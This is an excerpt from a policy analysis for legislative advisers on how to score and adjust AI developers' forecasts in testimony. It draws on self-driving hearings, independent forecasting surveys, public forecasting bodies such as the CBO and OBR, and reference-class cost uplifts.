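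These facts count against the claim that any state law on frontier AI will drive the industry out. They are almost no evidence about SB 1047, because SB 53 does not require shutdowns or audits and creates no new liability for catastrophes. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because leading developers already did much of what it required, so its supporters had forecast a small effect. OpenAI also had another reason to stay. In October 2025 it needed the California attorney general's consent to restructure, and Altman publicly promised then not to leave.

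The self-driving hearings are a better test of an AI industry's forecast about regulation, because the condition the companies warned about came true. In February 2017 every company on the panel asked Congress for federal action to help self-driving cars, and several warned against a patchwork of state laws. Lyft's witness called restrictive laws "the greatest potential obstacle" to the technology and said the worst scenario, a patchwork, was "well on its way to becoming reality". Volvo counted at least 50 new bills in 20 states in two months. A year earlier, Google's Urmson had told senators that 23 states had introduced 53 bills in two years, and that crossing from one state's rules to another's would be "unworkable".

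The House passed a bill in September 2017 to set national rules, but it died in the Senate the next year, and states kept writing their own. Waymo still expanded from one city to many. State rules sometimes slowed companies, as California's freeway ban did in November 2026, and Waymo might have grown faster under one national law. But the companies that failed mostly did so for other reasons. GM's driverless taxi company, Cruise, lost its California permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and GM stopped funding the service a year later. Making a car that could drive safely was a greater obstacle than the patchwork of state rules. Ableson had come closer to identifying this obstacle in 2016, when he said the technology still needed significant advances.

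The industry's interest explains the emphasis, because a company can ask Congress for a federal law but not for a solution to its engineering problem. An adviser should expect witnesses to overstate the obstacles that the committee can remove, and should ask what obstacles would remain if the committee granted the request.

### AI-written code and other forecasts about a company's own work

Amodei made his most quoted forecast to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, not to a legislature. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90 percent of the code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. The first deadline was September 2025 at the latest, and the second was March 2026.

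Anthropic's own later figure is the best check on Amodei's forecast. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that, in a securities filing of October 2026, the company said Claude had written more than 90 percent of its code contributions in September. If Anthropic passed 90 percent only that month, the forecast came true a year late even at Amodei's own company, which was likely to get there before most others. But in October 2025 he said the forecast was already true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with, which would make it about a month late there.

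But he had said "the code", not "our code", and most of the world's programmers do not work at AI companies. On the natural reading, the forecast had clearly failed by September 2025. The longer forecast failed too, since a share somewhat above 90 percent in September 2026 is not "essentially all". Still, the direction was right, and an official who believed the forecast but allowed an extra year or so would have been closer to the truth than one who ignored it because it sounded absurd. But the official who believed it would have been wrong to conclude that programmers had lost 90 percent of their work, because people still decide what to build and check the results.

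Altman made a similar forecast in his May 2025 testimony, and it came true on time. He wrote that in 2025 OpenAI would release tools "that can handle sophisticated software engineering" and agents for everyday tasks such as making doctor's appointments. OpenAI released Codex, its programming agent, eight days later, and ChatGPT agent in July. The forecast was easy to make because OpenAI was describing its own release schedule and one of the products was nearly ready.

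For 2026 he wrote that AI "may unlock a new wave of scientific breakthroughs" by designing experiments on climate, health and national security. The word "may" means the forecast cannot be proved wrong, but the year illustrates how a developer can be right about the scale of progress and wrong about the field. The clearest wave of results came in mathematics, which needs no experiments. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. His testimony would have been a poor guide for a committee deciding which laboratories to fund.

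### The record and its limits

| Forecast | Latest date it allowed | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo, February 2017: customers can buy an unsupervised car in selected cities | End of 2021 | Wrong |
| Lyft, February 2017: public pilot in a major city | End of 2017 | Right, with an engineer at the wheel |
| Carmakers' association, June 2017: no Level 5 cars on sale before 2025 | None | Right |
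| The same: Level 3 cars "could" appear within a year | June 2018 | About five years late in the US |
| Altman, May 2023: AI ends some jobs and creates better ones | None | First half probably true, second half too vague to score |
| Amodei, July 2023: substantial risk that AI supplies what biological attackers lack, without safeguards | July 2026 | Cannot be scored, though developers acted on the danger from 2025 |
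| OpenAI, August 2024: SB 1047 would drive engineers out of California | None | Cannot be scored, because the governor vetoed the bill |
| Amodei, March 2025, outside a legislature: AI writes 90 percent of code | September 2025 | Wrong in general, and up to a year late at Anthropic |
| Altman, May 2025: OpenAI releases software and task agents | End of 2025 | Right |
| Clark, June 2025: 50 gigawatts needed | End of 2027 | Open |

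Six of the ten forecasts have a clear result, and three of those were right. The correct ones were a company's plan for its own product, a pilot that Lyft could arrange within ten months, and a forecast that something would not happen soon. The other three were wrong because the event came late or has not happened. They predicted that a technology would reach ordinary customers or a whole industry, which depends on many people outside the company.

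That pattern is plausible, but three errors are too few to prove it. If developers' errors were equally likely to be early or late, all three would be late one time in eight by chance. An adviser also can't assume that developers' forecasts about AI in 2026 will be late because forecasts about cars in 2017 were. Independent forecasters have recently moved their own dates earlier, and a committee that automatically added five years to every developer's date would have been badly surprised by this year's progress in mathematics and programming.

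The record is also short because of how witnesses worded their forecasts. Four of the ten rows have no result, three of them because of the forecast's wording or a condition attached to it. Clark's forecast of powerful AI would be a fifth, since he said only that it "could be buildable". The table leaves out companies that said nothing definite, such as GM and Toyota in 2017, so it covers only developers who were willing to be specific.

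People also remember vivid forecasts best, such as Urmson's that his son would not need a driving licence, Zimmer's that car ownership would end, and Amodei's that AI would write 90 percent of code. All three were made outside a legislature and proved too early. Few people remember Bainwol's forecast of three decades, or that Urmson gave senators no date. An adviser who collects forecasts from headlines will therefore overestimate how extreme developers' forecasts are in sworn or written testimony, which lawyers have often softened.

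Scoring every forecast made at a hearing is fairer than scoring only the famous ones, because it doesn't select forecasts for being memorable. At the House hearing of February 2017, two of the four company witnesses gave a date for the arrival of a self-driving service, and one of those two forecasts came true. That result is less dramatic than the headlines suggest. A committee's staff could do the same for every AI hearing since May 2023 by listing the exact words of each statement about the future, including statements that have no date.

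## Independent forecasts of AI and the bodies that make them

An adviser who doubts a developer's forecast can compare it with those of several groups that forecast AI but don't sell it. Enough of these groups' forecasts have come due to judge their accuracy. They have made large errors too, but they have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, while developers have tended to expect new products to reach the public sooner than they did.

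### What 421 people expected of 2025

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that follows AI progress, asked people to forecast where AI would be at the end of the year. It recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and 421 replied. Epoch AI later worked with the organisers to compare the median answer with the outcome.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
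|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition problems | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
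| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The first five rows are benchmarks, standard sets of problems that researchers use to compare models. The forecasts for research problems and mathematics were almost exact. The cybersecurity forecast was the least accurate of the five, and the respondents' written reasons suggest why. Some thought the test was hard and did not look at how fast scores were rising. Others expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, because a model that does well in hacking competitions attracts scrutiny.

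The revenue forecast was about half the true figure. An outdated starting point explains part of the error. The survey gave the companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion, but OpenAI's share of that figure dated from August 2024, and by December the total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8 times. Even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, which is still far too low.

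Scepticism about AI cannot explain why the respondents failed to foresee how much customers would pay for it. They were more convinced than almost anyone that AI would progress quickly. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

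The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gives its own models. The median respondent put the chance at 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for the ability to act autonomously and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, and someone who had answered 50 percent each time would have done about as well as the median respondent. Epoch AI concluded that respondents had underestimated how much models could help people without expertise. But respondents were forecasting a company's decision about its own product, and when OpenAI first applied the higher rating for biology, in July 2025, it called this a precaution. The 30 percent forecast was clearly too low as a prediction of OpenAI's rating, but it is harder to say whether respondents underestimated the danger.

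### AI 2027, graded by its authors

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over software engineering and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. It makes many numerical predictions that can be checked. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked those for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. In July 2026, with more data, they raised this to about 75 percent. A development the scenario placed 12 months away would take about 18 months at the first rate and 16 at the second.

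The average combines errors in both directions. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than in the scenario. On SWE-Bench Verified, the scenario predicted a score of 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5 percent.

The method matters because Kokotajlo, who has since testified to a Senate subcommittee, and Lifland were grading their own predictions. Averaging by category of prediction gave between 58 and 66 percent, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. They preferred the first, less flattering method and explained why. They also disclosed an error in one of their original graphs, on the length of coding tasks AI could complete. Progress matched the curve they had meant to draw almost perfectly, but ran at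 only two thirds of the pace of the curve they had published. Few witnesses will be this candid with a committee, but an outside grader would still be better, since the choice of average alone can move the result by more than 20 points.

### Superforecasters and specialists

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, collects forecasts from subject specialists and from superforecasters, who have an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research showing that superforecasters stay accurate over several years.

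In 2022 the institute brought together 169 people from both groups to forecast threats to humanity. Outcomes are now known for 38 of the 172 questions, and four of those 38 were about what AI would be able to do. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of these four questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

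| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters were more surprised than the specialists every time. Both groups were far too optimistic about clean energy, so the superforecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the specialists $3.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group on its own beat a simple rule that extends the current trend, which works well for rare events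 and things that change slowly, the subject of many of the questions.

Short-term accuracy also did not show whose long-term view to trust. The institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Similarly, respondents to the AI Digest survey who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better on the 2025 questions than those who expected them later. An adviser can use a forecaster's record of predicting test scores a year ahead to judge their next forecast of test scores, but that record is little help in judging their view of 2040.

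The institute's forecasters have erred in both directions on biology. In one study, 46 specialists and 22 top forecasters predicted when AI would match the best of several teams of virologists on a written test of solving laboratory problems. Most said after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

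The same specialists had put the chance of people causing a large epidemic in 2028, by accident or on purpose, at 0.3 percent. They said they would raise it to 1.5 percent if AI passed that test. By their own reasoning, the risk was already five times their headline figure. Developers' testimony seldom includes a conditional forecast this precise.

The forecasters made the opposite error when they predicted the result of a trial of 153 novices that compared laboratory work with and without AI. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people for predictions.

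| Share of novices who would finish the main tasks | With AI | With only the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 40% | 30% |
| Median superforecaster | 16% | 8% |
| All 77 forecasters, median | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists knew the work best, but their forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because experts forget how hard their own craft is to learn. The sample included only 17 virologists, so the difference between the groups could be chance. The two biology studies suggest that forecasters underestimate how well AI will score on written tests and overestimate how much it helps people with practical tasks. Revenue does not fit this pattern, because customers evidently found AI more useful than forecasters expected.

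Since June 2025 the institute has also run a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry staff, policy researchers and superforecasters, which answers new questions every month or so. Some of its forecasts became outdated within weeks. In late 2025 the median specialist expected the best model to score 33 percent on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five.

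In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task that a model would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The specialists' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The panel's long-range forecasts are much more cautious than the developers'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, in the same survey, the median specialist saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expected this to happen in 2050. Together, these figures imply that the median specialist gives AGI by 2050 a 40 percent chance, which is half of 80 percent. The same calculation gives about 20 percent for 2039.

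Altman told senators he was confident of AGI by January 2029. The panel's forecast differs partly because it uses a far stricter definition of AGI than Altman's, requiring a system to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost. The rest of the gap is a real disagreement, and the panel's record on nearer-term questions is a reason to suspect that its forecast is too late.

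### Outsiders compared with developers

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders expected slightly faster progress than occurred, and Todd thought a reader who took "six months" from them to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

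The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million prize each. In 2025, the institute's panel gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or help to, by 2040. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

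He has something to gain from this conclusion, because critics had accused him of repeating company hype when he argued in March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030. He reports his own misses in full, which makes the comparison more credible. The choice of period is a bigger problem, because AI improved unusually fast over those 18 months, and any comparison made during an acceleration will favour whoever forecast the fastest progress. A comparison based on the 2017 self-driving hearings would have given the opposite ranking, with the carmakers' cautious trade association near the top and Volvo near the bottom.

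Most independent forecasters were also right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd finds none, though the shortfall in white-collar hiring may prove to be an early effect.

Outside AI, groups of forecasters have a good record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million settled questions on four forecasting platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often the events happened, but the researchers found systematic bias in some of the most consequential areas.

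### Forecasters with a legal mandate

The groups above are private, and no law gives them a right to information or requires them to admit mistakes. Legislatures have created public bodies for budgets and energy that have both this right and this duty.

Congress set up the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974 so it would not have to rely on the president's figures. The leaders of the two chambers appoint its director for four years, and either chamber can vote to remove the director. The CBO can by law obtain data directly from federal agencies. It estimates the cost of most bills that committees approve and makes no recommendations. It regularly publishes studies comparing its economic, tax and spending projections with what happened.

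The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) does similar work in the United Kingdom, where ministers used to publish their own economic forecasts. Under a 2011 act, the finance minister needs the consent of a parliamentary committee to appoint or dismiss the office's leaders. The act gives the office a right to any government information it reasonably needs and requires it to assess the accuracy of its own forecasts at least once a year. The office may not examine the effects of alternative policies, so an opposition party cannot ask it to cost a proposal, whereas a congressional committee can ask the CBO to do so.

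The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) is part of the Department of Energy, but its head can publish forecasts without anyone's approval. The president appoints and can dismiss the head. The law requires energy companies to answer the EIA's surveys, and the agency publishes retrospective reviews of its long-range projections.

| Body | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| CBO | 2010: 21 million people would have cover through the new health insurance marketplaces in 2016 | About 10 million |
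| OBR | June 2010: the economy would grow 5.7 percent by the middle of 2012 | 0.9 percent, on the data available in 2012 |
| EIA | 2005: the country would import 6.4 trillion cubic feet of liquefied natural gas in 2025 | It exported more than 5 trillion |

These are among the bodies' worst misses, so they don't represent typical accuracy. But they show that independence and good data don't ensure an accurate forecast when people or technology behave in a new way. The EIA had better information about American gas wells than anyone, but it could not foresee how cheaply companies would learn to extract gas from shale. The three bodies also base their forecasts on stated assumptions, usually that current law or announced policy will continue, so a later change in the law can make a reasonable projection wrong.

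An agency with a legal right to data may still be unable to get or keep it. In early 2024 the EIA ordered cryptocurrency miners to report how much electricity they used. The miners sued, and within weeks the agency had dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. AI developers have more money and more valuable secrets than the miners, so they may resist such orders even more strongly.

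### Why Congress closed its technology office

Congress once had its own body for questions like these, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the office. It cost about $20 million a year and produced about 750 studies, including the 1995 review of OSHA's cost estimates.

It closed that September. Republicans had won control of both chambers and had promised to cut Congress's own spending first, and a small office with no voters behind it was an easy target. Critics said its studies often took longer than a bill took to pass and duplicated other agencies' work. Some Republicans also thought it leaned towards the Democrats, partly because of its sceptical work on President Reagan's missile defence programme. Congress never repealed the law that created the office and could reopen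 it by funding it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has since taken over some of its work.

The Congressional Budget Office has angered both parties for 50 years and survived, probably because the budget process requires its estimates at a fixed point. No congressional procedure required reports from the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress defunded in 1995.

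### Who does parts of this for AI

The closest thing to an official assessment is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to the second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, provides part of the secretariat. Reviewers of the draft included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but the writers had full control of the text.

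Bengio and colleagues wrote that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down or stop, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. This describes the uncertainty fairly, but no outcome could prove it wrong. Their report is also published yearly, which is slow for this subject. In February it stated that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May, METR's figure was six times as long, if "reliably" means 80 percent of the time.

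The UK and US governments also test new models, through the UK institute and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, largely under voluntary arrangements with developers. This access gives these bodies inside knowledge that private forecasters lack, but their main job is to find out what a model can do now.

Epoch AI collects data on chips, data centres, revenue and benchmark scores, which other forecasters use as their starting point. METR measures task length and has occasionally asked for forecasts. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked eight specialists and ten superforecasters how fast AI would progress if models achieved certain hypothetical results. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago has also published work with the institute. One of its economists co-wrote *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026),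 though the paper carries the usual notice that the opinions are its writers' own.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, argues that forecasting institutions "should be independent of the organizations whose futures they are predicting". It calls for governments, universities and charities to fund several centres that check influential models, publish the results and continue from year to year. It stops short of proposing a single public body or a right to developers' data. The AI Safety Board that Senator Warner proposed would have had early access to new models, but its task was safety, not forecasting.

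### Designing a public forecaster for AI

A legislature that wanted such a body would first have to decide which questions it should answer. A forecast of when AGI will arrive attracts press coverage but is hard to score and rarely changes a vote. It is more useful to ask, as the CBO does, what will happen if a bill passes and what will happen if it does not. The epidemic study shows that forecasters can answer questions of this kind. Its median specialist thought the annual risk would reach 1.25 percent if AI let half of non-experts make a flu virus, but would fall to 0.4 percent if companies also protected their models against misuse and the law made sellers of synthetic DNA screen their customers.

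The second decision is whether to give the public body a legal right to see AI companies' internal evidence. Sarma and colleagues point out that the best evidence of how much AI is speeding up AI research, such as productivity data and records of code, belongs to the companies. Without that right, the body would depend on invitations, as METR did at Anthropic, and could publish only what the company left unredacted. A legal right would help, but the body would then have to keep trade secrets confidential, so outsiders could check less of its reasoning. It could still publish every forecast with a probability and a date, and let a few cleared reviewers see the reasoning it couldn't publish.

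Forecasts in this field need frequent revision. The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts several times a year, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the changes to both its model and its dates. A public body could do the same each quarter and publish an annual account of its errors, as British law requires of the Office for Budget Responsibility.

Publishing the exact questions matters as much as publishing the answers. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panellists would say in 2030 that each of three scenarios best matched AI progress, but it presented the answers as the probability of each scenario. A panellist who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 25 percent for a scenario they thought would not happen. An outside critic could spot the error only because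 the wording was public. The institute then corrected its report and acknowledged this in a note on its *Introducing LEAP*.

The most common objection to independent forecasts is that outsiders know less than the companies. This is plainly true of the next model's abilities, and the independent forecasts of 2022 to 2026 show how it reduces accuracy. The objection is weaker for jobs, electricity and the effects of a law, where the companies' inside knowledge matters less. It is also a reason to give a public body access to company data, so it is odd for a company to raise it while opposing such access.

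Funding is the next difficulty, because money from the AI industry reaches many of the people who assess it. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, which Epoch AI runs, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this until the day OpenAI announced a high score. Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute have both received grants from Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. None of this shows that anyone skewed a forecast, and forecasters have most often underestimated AI, which is not the error an investor would want. A committee should still know who paid for a forecast. Public funding avoids this problem, but legislators can withdraw it, as Congress did with the Office of Technology Assessment, so a budget fixed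 for several years would protect a forecasting body better than a declaration of independence.

Shared blind spots are harder to fix. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies belong to the same social networks, so their errors may be correlated. The field is also small, and its members take part in and comment on each other's work. Cotra came third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, works at METR and commented on the RAND report. Kokotajlo also commented on the RAND report, and his co-author Lifland commented on Epoch AI's review of the survey. Agreement among these groups may therefore reflect one opinion rather than several independent ones. Sarma and colleagues suggest bringing in economists who work with statistics, historians of technology and cognitive scientists, and asking them to explain where they disagree instead of seeking a consensus.

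A committee could now get a second opinion on a witness's claim from an AI system in minutes and at little cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that the best AI systems were probably as good as superforecasters on its test. In a tournament that summer, ten professional human forecasters finished only slightly ahead of the ten best AI systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that the gap could easily be due to chance. But most of the leading systems run on models from the companies that testify, and a model trained on what people have written about AI may repeat their mistakes. Even the RAND report that calls for independence from the developers used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to write most of its first draft, which RAND's researchers directed, checked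 and revised.

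## Adjusting a forecast and deciding what it justifies

An adviser who has written a forecast down, considered what the witness gains and looked up independent estimates may have several numbers that disagree, but the committee needs one number, or a range narrow enough to vote on. The best-tested way to correct a forecast comes from British transport planning, where the government has since the early 2000s made promoters of large projects raise their cost estimates by a percentage based on past overruns.

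### Learning from past errors

The Israeli team that took years longer than it expected to write a school curriculum knew enough to make a better forecast. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, recounts that when asked how similar teams had fared, the team's curriculum expert said that about 40 percent had given up and none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He had ignored this when making his own estimate.

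Reference class forecasting turns that question into a routine with three steps.

1. Choose the reference class. It must be large enough for useful statistics, but its cases must really resemble the new one. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, suggest at least 20 to 30 past projects.
2. Get the distribution of past errors. Compare each old forecast with its outcome, then line the errors up from smallest to largest.
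3. Move the new estimate by the error that matches the risk the decision maker will accept.

Flyvbjerg had data on 172 finished road projects. Half had overrun their budgets by no more than about 15 percent, and four fifths by no more than 32 percent. A planner who estimates that a road will cost £100 million would therefore set a budget of £115 million for an even chance of staying within it, or £132 million for an 80 percent chance. Planners call the added percentage an uplift.

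| Project | Uplift for an even chance | Uplift for an 80 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% |

A government that pays for hundreds of roads can use the smaller uplift, because savings on some will cover overruns on others. A city building one tramway with no spare money needs the larger uplift.

Consultants first used these uplifts in 2004, on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had allowed 25 percent for unexpected costs, which brought the total to about £320 million. Applying the rail uplifts instead gave £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80 percent chance. The following year the tram's planners claimed more than 95 percent certainty of staying within their funding, although the data available to them suggested a one-in-five risk of exceeding it. The tram eventually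 overran by 52 percent in real terms, according to Flyvbjerg and Budzier. A 57 percent uplift on the same budget would have covered that.

For other public projects, HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias* gives generic uplifts based on a review of 50 British projects. They start at 24 percent for ordinary buildings, 66 percent for unusual civil engineering and 200 percent for equipment and software development. To reduce an uplift, project teams need clear evidence that they have dealt with a cause of past overruns, and someone independent should verify it. In HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), a £100 million project starts with a £66 million uplift. Its planners then spend £10 million to remove a £30 million risk, which cuts the uplift to £36 million and the total from £166 million to £146 million. An AI developer could likewise earn a smaller correction by letting an outside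 body check the data behind its forecast.

### Whether the uplifts worked

*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) examined 39 large British transport projects approved after the change. Their costs exceeded the estimates by 5 percent on average, compared with 38 percent before. The government no longer held the older transport records, so the 38 percent figure comes from the review of 50 public projects of all kinds. The two groups therefore differed in more than the method.

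Park's comparison with 68 American projects from the same period is more convincing. The American planners, who did not use reference classes, aimed for a 70 percent chance of staying within budget, and 53 percent of their projects did. The British planners aimed for 50 percent, and 62 percent of their projects stayed within budget. The uplifts therefore seem to have removed the bias, but individual estimates were still imprecise, with British projects ranging from 58 percent under budget to 176 percent over. A larger budget also makes an overrun less likely without making the road any cheaper, and contractors may spend the extra money because it is there.

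Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 papers and found that the method usually beat conventional estimates, though it offered little to Icelandic road planners, whose forecasts were already good. In a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, reference class forecasting would have stopped some dams that lost money, but also some that were worth building. A committee that marks down every forecast it hears will similarly dismiss some warnings that were right.

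Flyvbjerg doubted that forecasters would use the method honestly when they gain from a wrong number. Kahneman, whose research inspired it, told Park that it should still work if an independent agency makes the correction. A legislature is well placed to do this because its own staff can adjust the developer's number. But they should not announce the correction in advance, or witnesses will change their forecasts to offset it.

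### Correcting a developer's "two years"

Suppose a developer testifies that a system will exist in two years. A proper reference class would contain at least 20 resolved forecasts by AI developers to legislatures, but the record so far has only six, so the adviser has to borrow a correction from elsewhere.

The closest measurement compares actual progress with the scenario *AI 2027*. Progress ran at 65 percent of the predicted pace on one count and 75 percent on a later one. At those rates, a two-year forecast becomes 3.1 or 2.7 years. HM Treasury's 54 percent uplift for the duration of equipment and software projects also turns two years into 3.1. The agreement is partly luck, because the Treasury's projects had contractors and a plan, and nobody has a complete plan for building powerful AI.

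| Basis for the correction | "Two years" becomes |
|---|---|
| 75 percent of the predicted pace | 2.7 years |
| 65 percent of the predicted pace | 3.1 years |
| Treasury uplift for equipment and software | 3.1 years |
| Todd's reading of company leaders, one to three times as long | 2 to 6 years |

The last row is the weakest because it extends a rule that Todd applied to six-month forecasts to a longer period. But its wide range is a useful warning against treating 3.1 years as precise. A committee planning around the forecast should prepare for the system to arrive in two years and not be surprised if it takes five.

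The same correction applies to Clark's June 2025 testimony. If "early 2027" means the end of March, he was looking about 21 months ahead. At 75 percent of the pace, that becomes 28 months, or October 2027, and at 65 percent it becomes 32 months, or February 2028. Clark said only that powerful AI "could be buildable" by his date, so the corrected dates are possibilities too.

Corrections like this go out of date. The 75 percent figure describes progress up to the middle of 2026, and METR has since estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. If that continues, an adviser who still lengthens every forecast by a third will expect powerful AI too late. The adviser should note the date of the last measurement and look for a newer one before each hearing.

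### Why one discount does not fit every forecast

Cutting every number from a developer by a third would have been a mistake for revenue forecasts made at the start of 2025. Independent forecasters expected only about half of the $30 billion a year that three AI developers together went on to reach. If a developer had correctly predicted $30 billion, an adviser applying the cut would have lowered it to $20 billion. The same forecasters thought OpenAI would probably not raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but it did. Cutting a developer's warning by a third would have made that error worse.

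| Kind of forecast | Likely direction of error | Strength of the evidence | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date when the public or a whole industry will use a technology | Too early | Weak: three clear misses, all late | Add a third to a half, and plan for a wide range |
| The company's own next product | Small | Weak: a few cases, mostly right | None |
| Test scores of coming models | Outsiders too low; developers unclear | Moderate, but from a period of fast progress | None; ask to see private results |
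| Revenue | Outsiders too low | Weak: one survey, one year | None; compare with signed contracts |
| Harm from the company's own models | Too low once a high figure is costly | Strong for banks, weak for AI | Never lower it; have an outsider test the model |
| Cost of a rule | Too high | Weak for companies' own estimates | Check unit cost and quantity; see if the vote changes at half the cost |
| Electricity demand | Too high | Strong for requests without commitments | Count only demand with penalties attached |
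| Jobs | Unknown | Almost none | Use a wide range |

Some rows have no percentage because nobody has measured one. HM Treasury had the same problem with the benefits of public projects, since its consultants lacked the data to recommend an uplift. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for judging proposals, requires appraisers to calculate a switching value for the option they prefer, which is the point to which its benefits could fall before it stopped being worthwhile.

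A committee can calculate a break-even point for job losses. A retraining programme that costs $1 billion and is worth $20,000 to each displaced worker who uses it breaks even at 50,000 workers. If a company forecasts that AI will displace 500,000 people who would use the programme, the forecast could be ten times too high and the programme would still break even. Members then don't need to settle whether the true figure is 500,000 or 300,000, because the programme is worth funding either way.

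### Combining two probabilities

Advisers often have to combine a developer's probability with an independent one. Greenblatt read Anthropic's "we expect" as about a 50 percent chance of powerful AI by mid-2027 and put his own estimate at 6 percent. The simple average is 28 percent.

Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of their product. A probability of 50 percent is odds of 1 to 1, and 6 percent is odds of 6 to 94, or about 0.064 to 1. Their geometric mean is about 0.25 to 1, or 20 percent. A third method is a weighted average. If an adviser gives the developer's forecast a weight of one quarter, the result is a quarter of 50 plus three quarters of 6, or 17 percent.

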